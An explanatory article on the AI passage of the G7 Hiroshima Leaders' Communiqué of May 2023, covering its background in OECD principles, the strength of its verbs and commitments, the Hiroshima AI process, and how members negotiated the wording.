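# The G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué of May 2023 and What It Said About Artificial Intelligence

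## The G7 and artificial intelligence before the Hiroshima summit

The G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué is the joint statement that the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of large industrial democracies, issued on 20 May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Most of its 40 pages concern war, nuclear weapons, the economy, energy, food and health. Artificial intelligence takes up one item of the preamble and part of paragraph 38. The leaders set "trustworthy AI" as a common goal, accepted that members would regulate AI in different ways, and told their ministers to start the "Hiroshima AI process", which would hold talks on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Much of the vocabulary in the AI passage comes from seven years of earlier diplomacy, and the communiqué does not define it.

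### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, through the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council, but never holds the group's presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). The group has no secretariat, no legal existence and, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), no "official members".

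The G7 began in November 1975, when six countries met at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to discuss currencies, trade and energy after the first oil crisis. The French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had proposed the meeting. Canada joined the next year. Russia later belonged too, making the group the G8, until the other members suspended it in 2014 over Crimea. The meetings carry weight because of the size of the members' economies. The G7 countries account for about 45 per cent of world output and a tenth of the world's people, according to *What is the G7 and how does it operate?* by Germany's development ministry, BMZ.

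The G7 has no secretariat, so its work is done by the country that holds the presidency, which runs from January to December. That country chooses the themes, hosts the summit, runs the ministerial and technical meetings, pays for them, and decides which outsiders to invite. Japan held the presidency for the seventh time in 2023, according to *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It hosted fifteen ministerial meetings that year, nine of them before the summit. One of the nine was the meeting of digital and technology ministers in Takasaki on 29–30 April, and much of the summit's AI language comes from their declaration.

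Leaders write very little of a G7 communiqué. Each has a sherpa, a senior official who negotiates the text beforehand, while deputies called sous-sherpas and working groups of officials handle the lower-level work. Members usually decide by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents, an archive of the group's texts. Wording that one or two members dislike therefore tends to be dropped or weakened. Kirton (2023), in *The Strong Performance of the 2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit*, gives an example from spring 2023. The draft communiqué contained an American proposal to replace the existing sector-by-sector sanctions on Russia with a near-total export ban. The EU and Japan thought this unrealistic and would not agree to it when the sherpas met in late April. Japan had suggested a shorter communiqué but did not get one.

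A G7 communiqué is a political promise that parliaments do not ratify and courts do not enforce. An EUbusiness question-and-answer page from the G8 years gives the usual view that summit decisions are not legally binding but are "'politically' very binding", because leaders take them in person and in public. Governments choose this form deliberately. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the UN's International Law Commission, records that several states regard flexibility and informality as the core value of such agreements.

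G7 commitments are politically binding, but a member can openly refuse to join one. At the 2017 summit Donald Trump refused to commit the United States to the Paris climate agreement, and the other members took the unusual step of singling out the United States in the final text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Compliance is usually better. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which Kirton directs, scored members at 91 per cent on the priority commitments of the 2022 summit and 88 per cent on the digital one. But these scores cover only a selection of commitments, and a government can comply with a loosely worded promise, like those in the AI text, without changing much.

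### AI on the agenda, 2016 to 2022

The G7 began discussing AI in 2016, during an earlier Japanese presidency. Its ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, this was the first such G7 meeting in twenty years. Two weeks earlier, The Japan Times (2016) had reported that the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research, including respect for human dignity and protection of privacy. According to the newspaper, she would also ask for deeper discussion with bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation where mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate policy.

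Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion with a view to guidelines for AI research and development, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, and the participating countries accepted, according to Tsuchiya's (2018) summary for a UN forum on the information society. The ministers did not adopt the eight principles, which they received as a handout. The ministry's list of the meeting's documents, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, records the AI paper as "distributed material", separate from the charter and the joint declaration. The Takamatsu meeting also established a preference for voluntary guidelines over regulation, which Japan brought back to the G7 seven years later.

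*Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, by the Japanese official Iida (2024), gives a timeline of the next steps. The ministers took up a vision of "human-centric AI" in Italy in 2017. In 2018, under Canada's presidency, innovation ministers and then the leaders worked on a common vision for the future of AI. G7 digital ministers met again in France in 2019, but by then the main drafting was happening at the OECD. Its digital policy committee had agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which grew to more than fifty people from governments, companies, unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the resulting Recommendation, generally known as the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it at their summit in Osaka. The G20 is a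 larger group than the G7 and includes China and Russia.

Iida's timeline leads directly from Takamatsu to the OECD, but it calls for some caution because Iida works for the ministry that made the 2016 proposal and later chaired the Hiroshima talks. The OECD's own history of the Recommendation does not mention Takamatsu and starts with a forum on AI that the organisation held in 2016. Japan certainly raised the subject early and wanted the OECD involved, but it is harder to tell how much of the 2019 text goes back to Takaichi's handout.

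The other institution to come out of these years was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and it started work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including every member of the G7. GPAI was meant to do practical work, while the OECD writes principles. It gathers experts into working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation, with support centres in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD. By the end of 2022 it had 29 members. The Hiroshima leaders named the OECD and GPAI when they wanted help with generative AI.

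G7 digital ministers continued to meet under the British presidency in 2021 and the German presidency in 2022. These meetings produced no binding rules on AI, and none of the participants had set out to write any.

### What "trustworthy AI" means

The Hiroshima communiqué uses the phrase "trustworthy AI" as though everyone knew what it meant. The meaning has to come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which all seven G7 countries had endorsed. At its adoption, AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counted the OECD's 36 members of the time and six other countries behind it. Its core is five principles, addressed to anyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

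- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
- Human-centred values and fairness. Those responsible should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values from design to retirement, with safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
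- Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable safety risk, and its data and decisions should be traceable.
- Accountability. The people and organisations behind a system should answer for how it works and for keeping to the other four principles.

The Recommendation does not include "trustworthy AI" in its list of defined terms. In OECD usage, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that the people responsible for it follow the Recommendation's principles, which leave them considerable discretion. Safeguards should be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, and risk management depends on each actor's role and ability to act. A government that passes a detailed AI statute and one that relies on voluntary codes can both truthfully say they are pursuing trustworthy AI. The phrase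 was therefore convenient for the G7, whose members disagreed about regulation.

A second part of the Recommendation calls on governments to invest in research, prepare workers for change and cooperate across borders. It also calls for global technical standards "for interoperable and trustworthy AI". Technical standards are voluntary specifications for how to build, test or manage a system. When diplomats describe rules as interoperable, they mean that different countries' requirements can work together without being identical. Both ideas appear again in paragraph 38 of the Hiroshima communiqué.

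G7 promises to pursue trustworthy AI are based on the Recommendation, which, like the communiqué, is a political commitment with no legal force. The OECD says that practice gives such texts "great moral force" and that governments that endorse one should do their utmost to carry it out.

The OECD's 2019 wording was also becoming outdated by the time of the Hiroshima summit, where leaders applied it to a problem that ChatGPT had brought to their attention. It defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which does not obviously cover producing an essay or a picture. The OECD did not add "content" to the list until November 2023, six months after the summit, to make clear that the principles cover generative AI. A further revision in May 2024 dealt with disinformation and with the means to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause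 undue harm.

### Spring 2023

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser talk to a capable language model. Within months, generative AI had gone from a specialist subject to a political one. Artists and writers accused developers of taking their work without permission, and some sued. Governments also worried about disinformation and privacy.

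Pressure to regulate AI happened to peak in the week of the summit. On Tuesday 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that governments would have to regulate AI, which he called "critical to mitigate the risks" of ever stronger models. European legislators were further along than those in the US and were already amending a bill. RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* reported both Altman's testimony and a vote earlier in May in which members of the European Parliament had taken a first step towards EU-wide rules for ChatGPT and other AI systems. The full parliament was to vote in June and then negotiate the final law with the member states.

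Kirton reports that in an interview on 15 May, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said that Japan, as the summit's host, meant to lead the debate on responsible use of AI. Kishida said it would start a "Hiroshima AI process" to create international rules for ChatGPT while protecting privacy. This went further than the communiqué the leaders signed five days later, which only mandated discussions.

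Even so, most people were not reading about AI that week. Kirton tracked the front page of the *Financial Times* and found digital stories of all kinds on 67 per cent of the days recorded between 1 and 12 May, and on 38 per cent in the week before and during the summit. Stories on democracy, chiefly the war in Ukraine, rose from 67 to 88 per cent. The sample is one newspaper over a few days, but the shift fits what happened in Hiroshima.

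### The summit of 19–21 May

The Government of Japan (2023) lists nine G7 participants: Kishida, Joe Biden of the United States, Emmanuel Macron of France, Olaf Scholz of Germany, Rishi Sunak of the United Kingdom, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Justin Trudeau of Canada, and Charles Michel and Ursula von der Leyen for the EU. Meloni left on Saturday night because of floods in northern Italy. Kishida had also invited the leaders of Australia, Brazil, Comoros, the Cook Islands, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Vietnam, and the heads of seven international organisations. Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, unexpectedly attended in person on the last day.

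Zelensky's visit and the question of F-16 fighter jets for Ukraine dominated the news. Nuclear disarmament was a personal cause for Kishida, the host, whose home town is Hiroshima, and the leaders began at the memorial to the victims of the 1945 bomb. The third large subject was economic security, which in practice meant supply chains and how to respond when a country, above all China, uses trade to apply pressure. The leaders issued separate statements on each of these subjects, and on clean energy and food security, but not on AI.

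AI is also absent from the titles of the nine working sessions that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists in *G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023). The leaders discussed it over the opening lunch, in a session that also covered the state of the international order and the world economy.

Kirton's count of commitments is a rough measure of how much attention the summit gave each subject. The summit's six documents contain 680 commitments, more than any previous G7 summit. They include 98 on food security, 84 on clean energy, 68 on Ukraine, and 60 on economic resilience and security. Digital issues, including AI, account for 18. Subjects that divide into many small promises score higher on this kind of count, and nuclear disarmament, despite its prominence, has only 17. The order of the communiqué is a simpler guide. The opening paragraph of the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations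 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) lists sixteen aims, with support for Ukraine first and AI governance last, after migration and human trafficking.

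## What the communiqué says about AI, clause by clause

The G7 (2023) communiqué has 66 numbered paragraphs and, by Kirton's count, 19,078 words. It mentions AI in two places: the last item of paragraph 1, which is the preamble's list of aims, and paragraph 38, under the heading "Digital". Paragraph 38 first lists AI among emerging technologies, next to the metaverse and quantum technology. The next seven sentences deal with AI alone and total about 250 words, a little over one per cent of the document.

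The communiqué contains 415 of the summit's 680 commitments, including all 18 classed as digital. The number on AI is well below 18, because Kirton sorted commitments by section heading and the "Digital" section also covers data flows, undersea cables and smart cities.

### How much each verb promises

Most sentences in the passage open with "we" and a verb, and the strength of the promise depends largely on the verb. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), written by scholars in Toronto who count G7 commitments, treats a statement as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future, and addressed to the members themselves. The verb mostly decides whether it is politically binding. There is some evidence that the choice of verb matters in practice, since in a study of more than 200 G20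 commitments summarised in the manual, the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than any other factor tested.

The rules postdate the summit and leave room for judgement. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000) counted "urge" and "call on" as commitments, while the current manual generally does not. Both exclude "welcome", "emphasize" and "recognize the importance". The table applies the current rules to the AI text, with the strongest verbs at the top.

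| Leaders' verb | What they attached to it | Is it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| "task" | Ministers are to set up the Hiroshima AI process | Yes, as a direct order |
| "commit" | Open, multi-stakeholder work on AI standards | Yes |
| "are determined to" | International discussions on AI governance | Yes, but only to talk |
| "support", "encourage" | Tools, technical standards, work by the OECD and GPAI | Sometimes, depending on context |
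| "stress", "recognize" | Interoperability, fair procedures, differences between members | Generally no |
| "welcome" | The ministers' action plan on interoperability | No |

"Task" ranks above "commit" here because leaders can give their ministers orders, and anyone can later check whether the ministers carried them out. It is much harder to check whether a government has "further advanced" an approach.

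### The preamble item

The communiqué's preamble divides the G7's sixteen aims into two lists. The first has six aims, introduced by "We are taking concrete steps to", and the leaders backed these with separate reference documents. The second has ten, introduced by "We are determined to work together and with others to". AI is the last aim in the second list and has no reference document.

The leaders say they "are determined to" "advance international discussions" on "inclusive" AI governance and interoperability, to achieve their "common vision and goal of trustworthy AI". "Are determined to" is strong wording, but it commits the leaders only to discussions. The Global Governance Program, which judges commitments partly by the strength of the promised action, rates promises to consider something or attend a meeting as weak, and a promise to advance discussions is similar. The leaders also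 did not explain "inclusive", which could mean including poorer countries, companies, civil society or all of them.

The item ends with the phrase "in line with our shared democratic values". This restricts what counts as trustworthy AI, so a reliable system used for censorship would presumably not qualify. The phrase also implies a contrast with governments that do not share those values, although the item names none.

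### Values, companies and standards

Paragraph 38 begins with a complaint that the international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with technical change. In areas such as AI, the leaders continue, governance of the digital economy "should continue to be updated" in line with democratic values. This time they list the values:

- fairness, accountability, transparency and safety;
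- protection from online harassment, hate and abuse;
- respect for privacy and human rights, fundamental freedoms and the protection of personal data.

Hiroki Habuka's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that the first four mirror the OECD's AI Principles. Much of the rest applies to social media at least as well as to AI. Habuka also lists online harassment and threats to children among the AI risks the leaders identified, which reads a little too much into the paragraph. The leaders raised harassment in connection with the whole digital economy, and they raised child sexual abuse as a problem for online platforms to tackle.

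In the sentence on values, the leaders did not say who should update the governance of AI, or when. Under the Toronto rules, "should" usually signals a commitment, but perhaps not in the passive, as the leaders used it here.

The leaders were firmer about companies. They wrote that "We will work with technology companies" to drive responsible innovation and ensure that safety and security come first. This commitment covers technology in general, so it includes AI without naming it. It describes a partnership that a government could carry out through voluntary talks with developers.

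Paragraph 38 uses the word "commit" only once, at the start of the seven sentences on AI, where the leaders commit to "further advancing multi-stakeholder approaches to the development of standards for AI". "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The promise therefore concerns who takes part in writing standards and does not specify what the standards should require.

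The leaders added that this work should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Technical standards are voluntary and laws are not, so the natural reading is that standards may help people apply a law but may not replace it. The phrase protected any member that chose to legislate, and members without an AI law lost nothing by agreeing to it. The leaders mentioned no particular law, but in May 2023 the phrase chiefly protected the EU, whose AI bill was unfinished.

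In the second half of the same sentence, the leaders "recognize the importance" of procedures that are open, impartial and inclusive, and that serve fairness, privacy and transparency. Habuka considers this focus on procedure a highlight of the text, since the OECD principles did not explicitly address openness or fair process in general. It adds to the vocabulary, but "recognize the importance" is standard language that commits nobody to anything. The leaders also wrote "responsible AI" here instead of "trustworthy AI", without saying whether they meant something different.

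### One goal, different rules

The next sentence deals with the members' disagreement about regulation. In it, the leaders "stress the importance" of international discussions and of interoperability between AI governance frameworks, and "recognize" that "approaches and policy instruments" for achieving trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members".

The G7 members therefore share a goal, but their instruments for reaching it vary. Habuka's quotation starts too late in the sentence, at "the common vision and goal", which makes the goal itself seem to vary. Habuka's main point, that the leaders did not try to harmonise their rules, still holds. Habuka contrasts the comprehensive, binding regulation of the EU and Canada with the sector-specific guidance of Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

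No member had to change its AI policy because of this sentence. Its practical value was that the word "interoperability" gave officials a shared task they could work on without first settling whether AI needed a law. But the leaders set no test for when two frameworks are interoperable, so nobody could say that a member had failed.

The leaders "support" the development of "tools for trustworthy AI" through international organisations, and "encourage" the development and adoption of international technical standards. Habuka interprets "tools" broadly, to include regulatory frameworks, risk assessment methods, audits and possibly certification schemes.

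Habuka's examples of technical standards that could help come from the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. They include a standard for assessing how well a machine-learning system classifies things. If two countries have different AI laws but both accept that standard, an auditor in one can test a system and report results that a regulator in the other understands, and the developer may not need a second test.

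CSIS also published Habuka's two reservations about this. The first is that fairness and explainability depend partly on social judgement, so a purely technical measure cannot settle them. The second is that the G7 did not explain how standards should relate to regulation. A company that meets a standard may still be breaking the law if the standard does not match a country's legal requirements or how its courts assign liability. The phrase "respectful of legally binding frameworks" gives law priority over standards but does not make them consistent.

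Oddly, the leaders "commit" to an open process for writing standards but only "encourage" their adoption.

### Generative AI and the order to ministers

The first three of the passage's seven sentences could have been written in 2019. The fourth introduces generative AI, which the leaders call "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". They "recognize the need to immediately take stock" of its opportunities and challenges. "Immediately" is the most urgent word in the AI text, but the main verb, "recognize", is weak. The phrase is a borderline case under the Toronto rules, which count "we emphasize the need" for members to do something as a commitment but not "reaffirm the need for".

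The leaders then encourage the OECD and similar bodies to "consider analysis" of the effects of new policies, and ask GPAI to run practical projects. The OECD could meet its request by considering an analysis without carrying one out, and the Global Governance Program classes "consider" as weak. The program still treats requests to the OECD as promises by the G7 itself, because the members have enough influence there to get the work done. The request to GPAI is more direct, although the leaders did not specify a project.

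Then comes the order. The leaders "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI. They attached several conditions:

- the ministers must work through a G7 working group;
- they must proceed "in an inclusive manner";
- they must cooperate with the OECD and GPAI;
- they have a deadline at the end of the year, though it is unclear for what.

This order is the most definite part of the AI text. Paragraph 38 gives ministers two other orders, on the metaverse and on digital trade, but those only require them to "consider" what might be done, while the AI order requires them to set something up. Juricevic's criteria for an ambitious commitment include a specific measure, a target date and a new institution, and the order has at least the beginnings of all three. Its weakness is that the leaders asked for discussions, not for rules, a code of conduct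 or even a report.

They suggested five themes for the talks:

- **Governance.** This could cover almost anything, from national laws to a company's internal controls.
- **Intellectual property, including copyright.** The complaints of artists and writers against developers fall under this heading.
- **Transparency.** The leaders did not say whether they meant labels on AI-generated content, disclosure of training data or something else.
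- **Foreign information manipulation, including disinformation.** In paragraph 47 the leaders describe this as designed to undermine trust in democratic institutions, and condemn Russia's use of it. The word "foreign" leaves out falsehoods spread by a member's own politicians or citizens, and a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.
- **Responsible use of the technologies.** This is as broad as governance, but directed more at users.

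The leaders wrote that the discussions "could include topics such as" these five, so ministers could drop any of them or add others.

In the last sentence on AI, the leaders "welcome" an action plan for interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI. The plan is the fifth annex to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), from the ministers' meeting in Takasaki three weeks earlier. In paragraph 39 the leaders "endorse" another annex from that meeting, on data flows. "Endorse" is the stronger word in G7 usage, because leaders who endorse a plan adopt it as their own.

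### "By the end of this year"

The deadline in the order to ministers is ambiguous. The leaders tell ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". If "by the end of this year" modifies "establish", the ministers had until 31 December 2023 to set up the process and could start talking in January 2024. If it modifies "discussions", the talks themselves had to take place, or perhaps finish, in 2023.

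Japan, which chaired the summit, published support for both readings in the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a compilation of the summit's digital texts. In the provisional Japanese translation of paragraph 38, the leaders instruct ministers to create the process within the year. The summary of the leaders' lunch on 19 May sets a tighter timetable, with ministers to discuss generative AI promptly and report their results by the end of the year.

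The members negotiated the English text, but Japan wrote the translation and the summary on its own, so neither of those is conclusive about what the members agreed. The summary is still probably the better guide to what the leaders expected, because it describes their conversation. The translator had to attach the deadline to something and may have picked the nearest verb. A report within the year also suited Japan, whose presidency ended in December.

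The looser reading soon stopped mattering in practice. On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met online as part of a process they described as "established by G7 Leaders". If the deadline applied only to establishing the process, the G7 had met it almost four months early.

### What the leaders left out

Paragraph 38 contains no definition of trustworthy AI. The leaders mention the OECD several times but never the AI Principles behind the phrase.

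The communiqué also imposes no binding duties. The leaders did not require developers to test their systems, report accidents or obtain a licence, or promise to pass laws that would. The sentence on differing approaches shows why, since a duty that applied in every member state would have been the kind of common rule they had just agreed not to seek.

The passage also includes no funding, which is less common in this communiqué. Elsewhere, the leaders aim to mobilise up to $600 billion for infrastructure, promise more than $21 billion for humanitarian crises and cite contributions of over $48 billion to global health. They gave the Hiroshima AI process no budget or staff, so the work would fall to existing ministries and to the OECD and GPAI.

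The leaders did not mention catastrophic risk or the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. Paragraph 38 refers to "opportunities and challenges" but does not use the word "risk". The leaders' list of values includes "safety", which could cover such dangers, but nothing around it suggests that they had them in mind. Habuka reads the leaders' and ministers' texts together and finds more concern about harmful content than about problems inherent in AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. The ministers could still discuss severe risks, because the list of topics was open.

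The communiqué also doesn't mention AI in some sections where a reader might expect it. The leaders discuss technology with military uses in paragraph 5, export controls on microelectronics in paragraph 30, retraining for workers in paragraph 36, and terrorists' use of emerging technologies in paragraph 48. Some of these topics clearly bear on AI. Advanced models run on advanced chips, for example. But the leaders don't make the connection, and they treat AI almost entirely as digital policy.

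### Data flows and "authoritarian approaches"

The closest link is with paragraph 39, which follows directly and does not name AI. Its main subject is "Data Free Flow with Trust", an initiative to let data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, launched it at Davos in 2019. Habuka explains that it matters for AI because a system's performance depends heavily on its data, and people can hardly trust a system if they cannot trust the data its developers trained it on.

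Kishida made the same connection at the lunch on 19 May. According to the Japanese summary from Japan's Cabinet Office, he asked for help in setting up an international framework for data flows, partly to build "human-centred, trustworthy AI". The English summary, which Kirton reprints, leaves out that reason. Both summaries record that he offered Japanese money for the framework. The leaders returned to AI the next day in their session on economic security, where, according to the English summary, they again discussed "the importance of data". They published the communiqué that afternoon.

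The leaders were more demanding about data than about AI. In paragraph 39 they approved a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, and told ministers to "deliver substantive outcomes and subsequently report back to us". Paragraph 38 has no such instruction for the Hiroshima AI process, perhaps partly because the data initiative was already four years old.

In paragraph 39, the leaders also state what "shared democratic values" only implies, that they seek "to counter the influence of authoritarian approaches". They want people to have more trust in "our digital ecosystem". They did not define authoritarian approaches or name a country. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) interprets the phrase as restrictions on internet freedom, including censorship, surveillance, internet shutdowns and biometric tracking. AI can assist with several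 of these, so the sentence is relevant to how governments use AI.

This was the only digital commitment among the twenty that the G7 Research Group assessed after the summit. The members scored 94 per cent, and only Italy fell short of full compliance. The evidence the assessors accepted for Canada included a voluntary code for developers of generative AI. But they were scoring a broad promise about digital trust, and they did not assess any of the AI sentences in paragraph 38.

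## How the AI text was negotiated

The AI passage developed over about five weeks in April and May 2023, and most of its sentences began in a declaration by the G7's digital ministers. Japan pushed the subject from the start. According to Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, Kishida met Sam Altman on 10 April, and Japan was the first country Altman visited as OpenAI's chief executive. Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, attended the meeting. Kihara (2023), in the newsletter *Seiji dayori*, explains that the government wanted to hear from developers first and considered international rules important because AI crosses borders.

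On 19 April, a month before the summit, Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT in Hiroshima. "International rules need to be created," he said, according to BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). The same day, The Japan Times (2023) described a draft of the digital ministers' statement and added that the leaders would probably mention generative AI in their own. The leaders' wording depended on governments that disagreed about whether AI needed a law.

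### The members' positions

The EU was the furthest along in regulating AI. In 2021 the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which would sort AI systems by risk and put binding duties on the riskier ones. On 27 April, two days before the digital ministers met, European lawmakers reached a preliminary deal on a new draft that included copyright protections for generative AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, expected a political agreement within the year. The Act would also bind France, Germany and Italy, so half of the G7's eight participants, counting the EU, had a stake in it.

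These four disagreed on some points. Italy had taken ChatGPT offline in March while it investigated a possible breach of data protection rules, and lifted the ban only on 28 April. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed a pause in AI development and wanted innovation to continue within "certain guardrails that democracies have to set". Carrier Management (2023) also reports that he promised France would make some exceptions for small developers under the EU law.

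Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger digital bill then before parliament, would also have put binding duties on those responsible for "high-impact" systems. Britain, in a white paper that March, instead asked existing regulators to apply a few shared principles and proposed no AI statute for the time being. The United States had no general federal AI law and relied on existing agencies and voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework that its National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January.

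Japan had taken no direct steps to regulate AI, and its government was openly enthusiastic about it. Sim counted at least six cabinet ministers who had publicly promoted ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity. An unnamed government source compared Japan to a tortoise overtaking hares that were resting "due to regulations". On the eve of the ministers' meeting, the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, put it more diplomatically, saying he hoped the G7 would agree on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", The Jakarta Post reported.

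Kishida's call for international rules was compatible with his government's dislike of strict regulation, which gave it good reason to help write those rules before someone else's law became the model.

### The ministers meet in Takasaki

The digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Three Japanese ministers chaired the meeting: Nishimura, the digital minister Taro Kono and the communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto.

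The best account of the drafting comes from the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese daily that obtained drafts in mid-April. In these, the members aimed for coherent governance of AI and shared evaluation criteria, according to the Yomiuri report in Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023). According to a second Yomiuri report, which Asia News Network (2023) carried after the meeting, European negotiators strongly resisted a policy of seeking consistent AI rules. The declaration also left out a phrase that negotiators had considered on assessing AI models under common standards. The EU wanted to call intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal". The ministers settled on the word "interoperability" at Japan's initiative.

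Although the EU was the keenest regulator in the group, it opposed consistent rules. According to the newspaper, the Europeans were believed to fear that Japan and the United States would weaken any common standard, leaving the EU unable to apply its own tougher law. That is plausible, but the newspaper's sources are unnamed, and no European official has confirmed it on the record. Vestager was warmer in public at the time, telling Reuters that the meeting's conclusions showed "we are definitely not alone in this".

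The declaration fits the Yomiuri account fairly well. The G7 ministers wrote that tools for trustworthy AI "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". Comparable assessments don't require a common standard, since two regulators can compare results without agreeing on a pass mark. The ministers also praised the OECD for mapping what different frameworks for trustworthy AI have in common and where they differ, which is useful to governments that intend to keep those differences.

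On generative AI, the ministers promised only to take stock and hold more discussions. They asked the leaders only to "take note" of the Takasaki talks, but the leaders went on to copy much of the ministers' text.

In the short accompanying action plan, Annex 5, the G7 (2023) ministers resolved to tell more people about work on international technical standards for AI, help them take part in it, and encourage adoption of the results. They would also "endeavor" to hold a workshop or roundtable on how governance frameworks could work together, where experts from the member countries would discuss risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes. They welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on ways to measure trustworthiness, and wanted developing countries to adopt the OECD AI Principles. The plan has no deadlines and assigns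 no tasks to particular members.

Even the plan's title may reflect the argument. The published English title refers to promoting interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI". In a Japanese summary of the meeting, the Cabinet Office of Japan gives the English title as interoperability "between AI governance frameworks". This is more ambitious because frameworks include laws. The summary may have been based on an earlier draft, or the wording may be a loose rendering, since the ministers used both phrases in the plan's text.

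There were other difficult subjects in Takasaki besides AI, which may not even have been the main one. In *April 30th Press Conference*, Kono celebrated a deal on cross-border data flows and thanked officials who had "worked through the night". He brought up generative AI near the end, mostly as another reason to care about data. But one participant told the Yomiuri that the discussions of AI were "very intense", and another said that every minister had raised the subject.

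### From Takasaki to the summit

The text then moved from the digital ministries to the sherpas. Japan's sherpa was Keiichi Ono, a senior foreign ministry official. Ono (2023) described the preparations in an article for the journal *Gaiko*, giving the AI process a single sentence in a paragraph on digital policy. He mentioned no dispute over AI. On the presidency's influence, he wrote that the other members work over the chair's ideas but respect them as far as possible. He also wrote that Japan had turned the communiqué's preamble into a list of points to make it clearer and more forceful for outsiders.

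Kirton gives a fuller account of the sherpa talks and reports several disputes, none of them over AI. One was the quarrel over a near-total ban on exports to Russia. Another was over natural gas. Germany wanted the leaders to approve new public investment in it, as they had in 2022, but France and Britain replied that the energy emergency had passed and that more gas was incompatible with the G7's climate goals. Some members, including the United States, also disliked the term "Global South". By 2 May the sherpas were planning five separate statements to go with the communiqué. The four that Kirton describes concerned nuclear non-proliferation, food, economic security and gender equality.

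The sherpas may have had little left to argue about on AI, since the ministers had already found wording everyone could accept. But Kirton's account of the disputes relies heavily on newspaper reports, and newspapers had more reason to pursue a leak about sanctions than one about technical standards. A disagreement over a few words in paragraph 38 could easily have gone unreported.

Kishida meanwhile kept AI in the news at home. On 9 May he met a group of AI experts, one of whom spoke to him in an imitation of his own voice, using a deepfake program that had learned it in two hours. Two days later he opened the first meeting of Japan's AI Strategy Council, a new body of ministers and outside experts. In an interview on 15 May he named the "Hiroshima AI process", a name the ministers had not used in Takasaki. He announced it four days before the leaders met, so Japan had probably already cleared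 the idea with the other members, though no published account gives the date.

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May at a working lunch that began at about 1.45 pm and lasted some 80 minutes. The Japanese Cabinet Office's summary covers four subjects: the international order, the world economy, digital matters (including data flows) and trade. The leaders agreed that generative AI and immersive technologies needed governance in line with G7 values, and referred generative AI to their ministers. That evening, MLex's *G7 ministers to discuss AI governance and report results by year-end* (2023) reported the decision, drawing on the official statement. The leaders published the communiqué the next afternoon.

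Two of Kishida's aides later described the year-end deadline differently. Kihara wrote that the leaders had agreed to create the process by the end of the year, while Ono wrote that a working group had already started so that it could report to the leaders by then.

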